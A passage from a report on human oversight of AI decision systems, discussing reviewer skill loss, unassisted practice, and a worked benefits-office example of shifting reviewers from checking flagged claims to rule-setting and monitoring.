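Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that organisations rotate people between assisted and unassisted work. They are especially concerned about beginners, who may never develop the skills that experienced staff risk losing. They present no trial of scheduled practice.

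A flight simulator study of 16 airline pilots, reported by Casner and colleagues in 2014, suggests which skills reviewers should practise. The pilots' handling of the controls had held up fairly well, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Reviewers would similarly need to practise weighing a whole file, not just following the steps on the screen.

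At the benefits office, the reviewers could decide 20 claims a week without knowing whether the system had flagged them. If ten were flagged claims that needed a review anyway, only the ten unflagged ones would be extra work, taking six of the reviewers' 120 hours. After recording their decisions, the reviewers could see the system's output and reconsider any disagreement. The office would also get a regular sample of human judgements, and comparing these with the system's could reveal a decline in either.

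Practising without the AI is harder to justify where the AI is clearly better and a mistake can hurt someone. A patient should not have a worse examination so that the doctor can maintain a skill. Doctors could practise on recordings of old examinations, or examine the patient unaided and have the AI check for missed growths before the examination ends. If nobody will need the skill to check the system or take over from it, the organisation can spend the practice time on something else.

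### From single cases to rules

If reviewers add little to most individual decisions, an organisation can move some reviewers to work that affects many decisions at once. SiliconANGLE (2026) recommends involving people in designing an agent's work instead of in approving its requests. Passi and Singh identify three practices for overseeing agents: auditing finished work, monitoring work in progress and steering the agent while it works.

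Ghanem reaches a similar division by asking what machines cannot supply. Different models and other software can provide some independent checks, but people still have to decide what the system should do, answer for the results and keep the power to stop it. For instance, a program can check whether an agent followed the office's rule on monthly income, but not whether that rule treats market traders fairly.

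The benefits office could move two of its four reviewers from flagged claims to this kind of work. Suppose they find the fault with uneven income, and the provider's repair removes 70 of the 120 wrong flags. The other two reviewers then have 130 flagged claims a week, with almost 28 minutes for each. If they still uphold 30% of the 50 remaining wrong flags, 15 people a week wrongly lose a payment instead of 36.

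But the wrong flags may have no common cause. The two remaining reviewers would have 18 minutes for each of the 200 claims. If haste led them to uphold 45% of the wrong flags, 54 people a week would lose payments they were entitled to. Before moving anyone, the office should therefore check whether the mistakes follow a pattern, for example by re-examining a sample of past decisions.

Moving people from reviewing individual decisions to writing rules and monitoring has drawbacks, even where it reduces mistakes. People who write rules cannot foresee every case, such as a trader whose customer paid three months of bills at once. Monitoring usually detects a fault only after it has harmed several people, whereas a reviewer can stop a wrong decision before it takes effect. A claimant may also reasonably want a person to read her file before she loses her income, and to be able to explain the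 decision to her.

The people who set the rules also gain a great deal of power. A rule-setter who gives in to pressure from the head of claims can affect all 10,000 claims a week, whereas a reviewer who does so may harm one claimant. Rule-setters therefore need at least as much independence as the reviewers whose work they replace.

Monitoring also depends on what reviewers learn from individual cases. The risk officer was able to trace the fault with uneven income because reviewers had read the files and recorded why they overrode the flags. Without those records, the office would rely much more on appeals, which reveal only a few of the mistakes.
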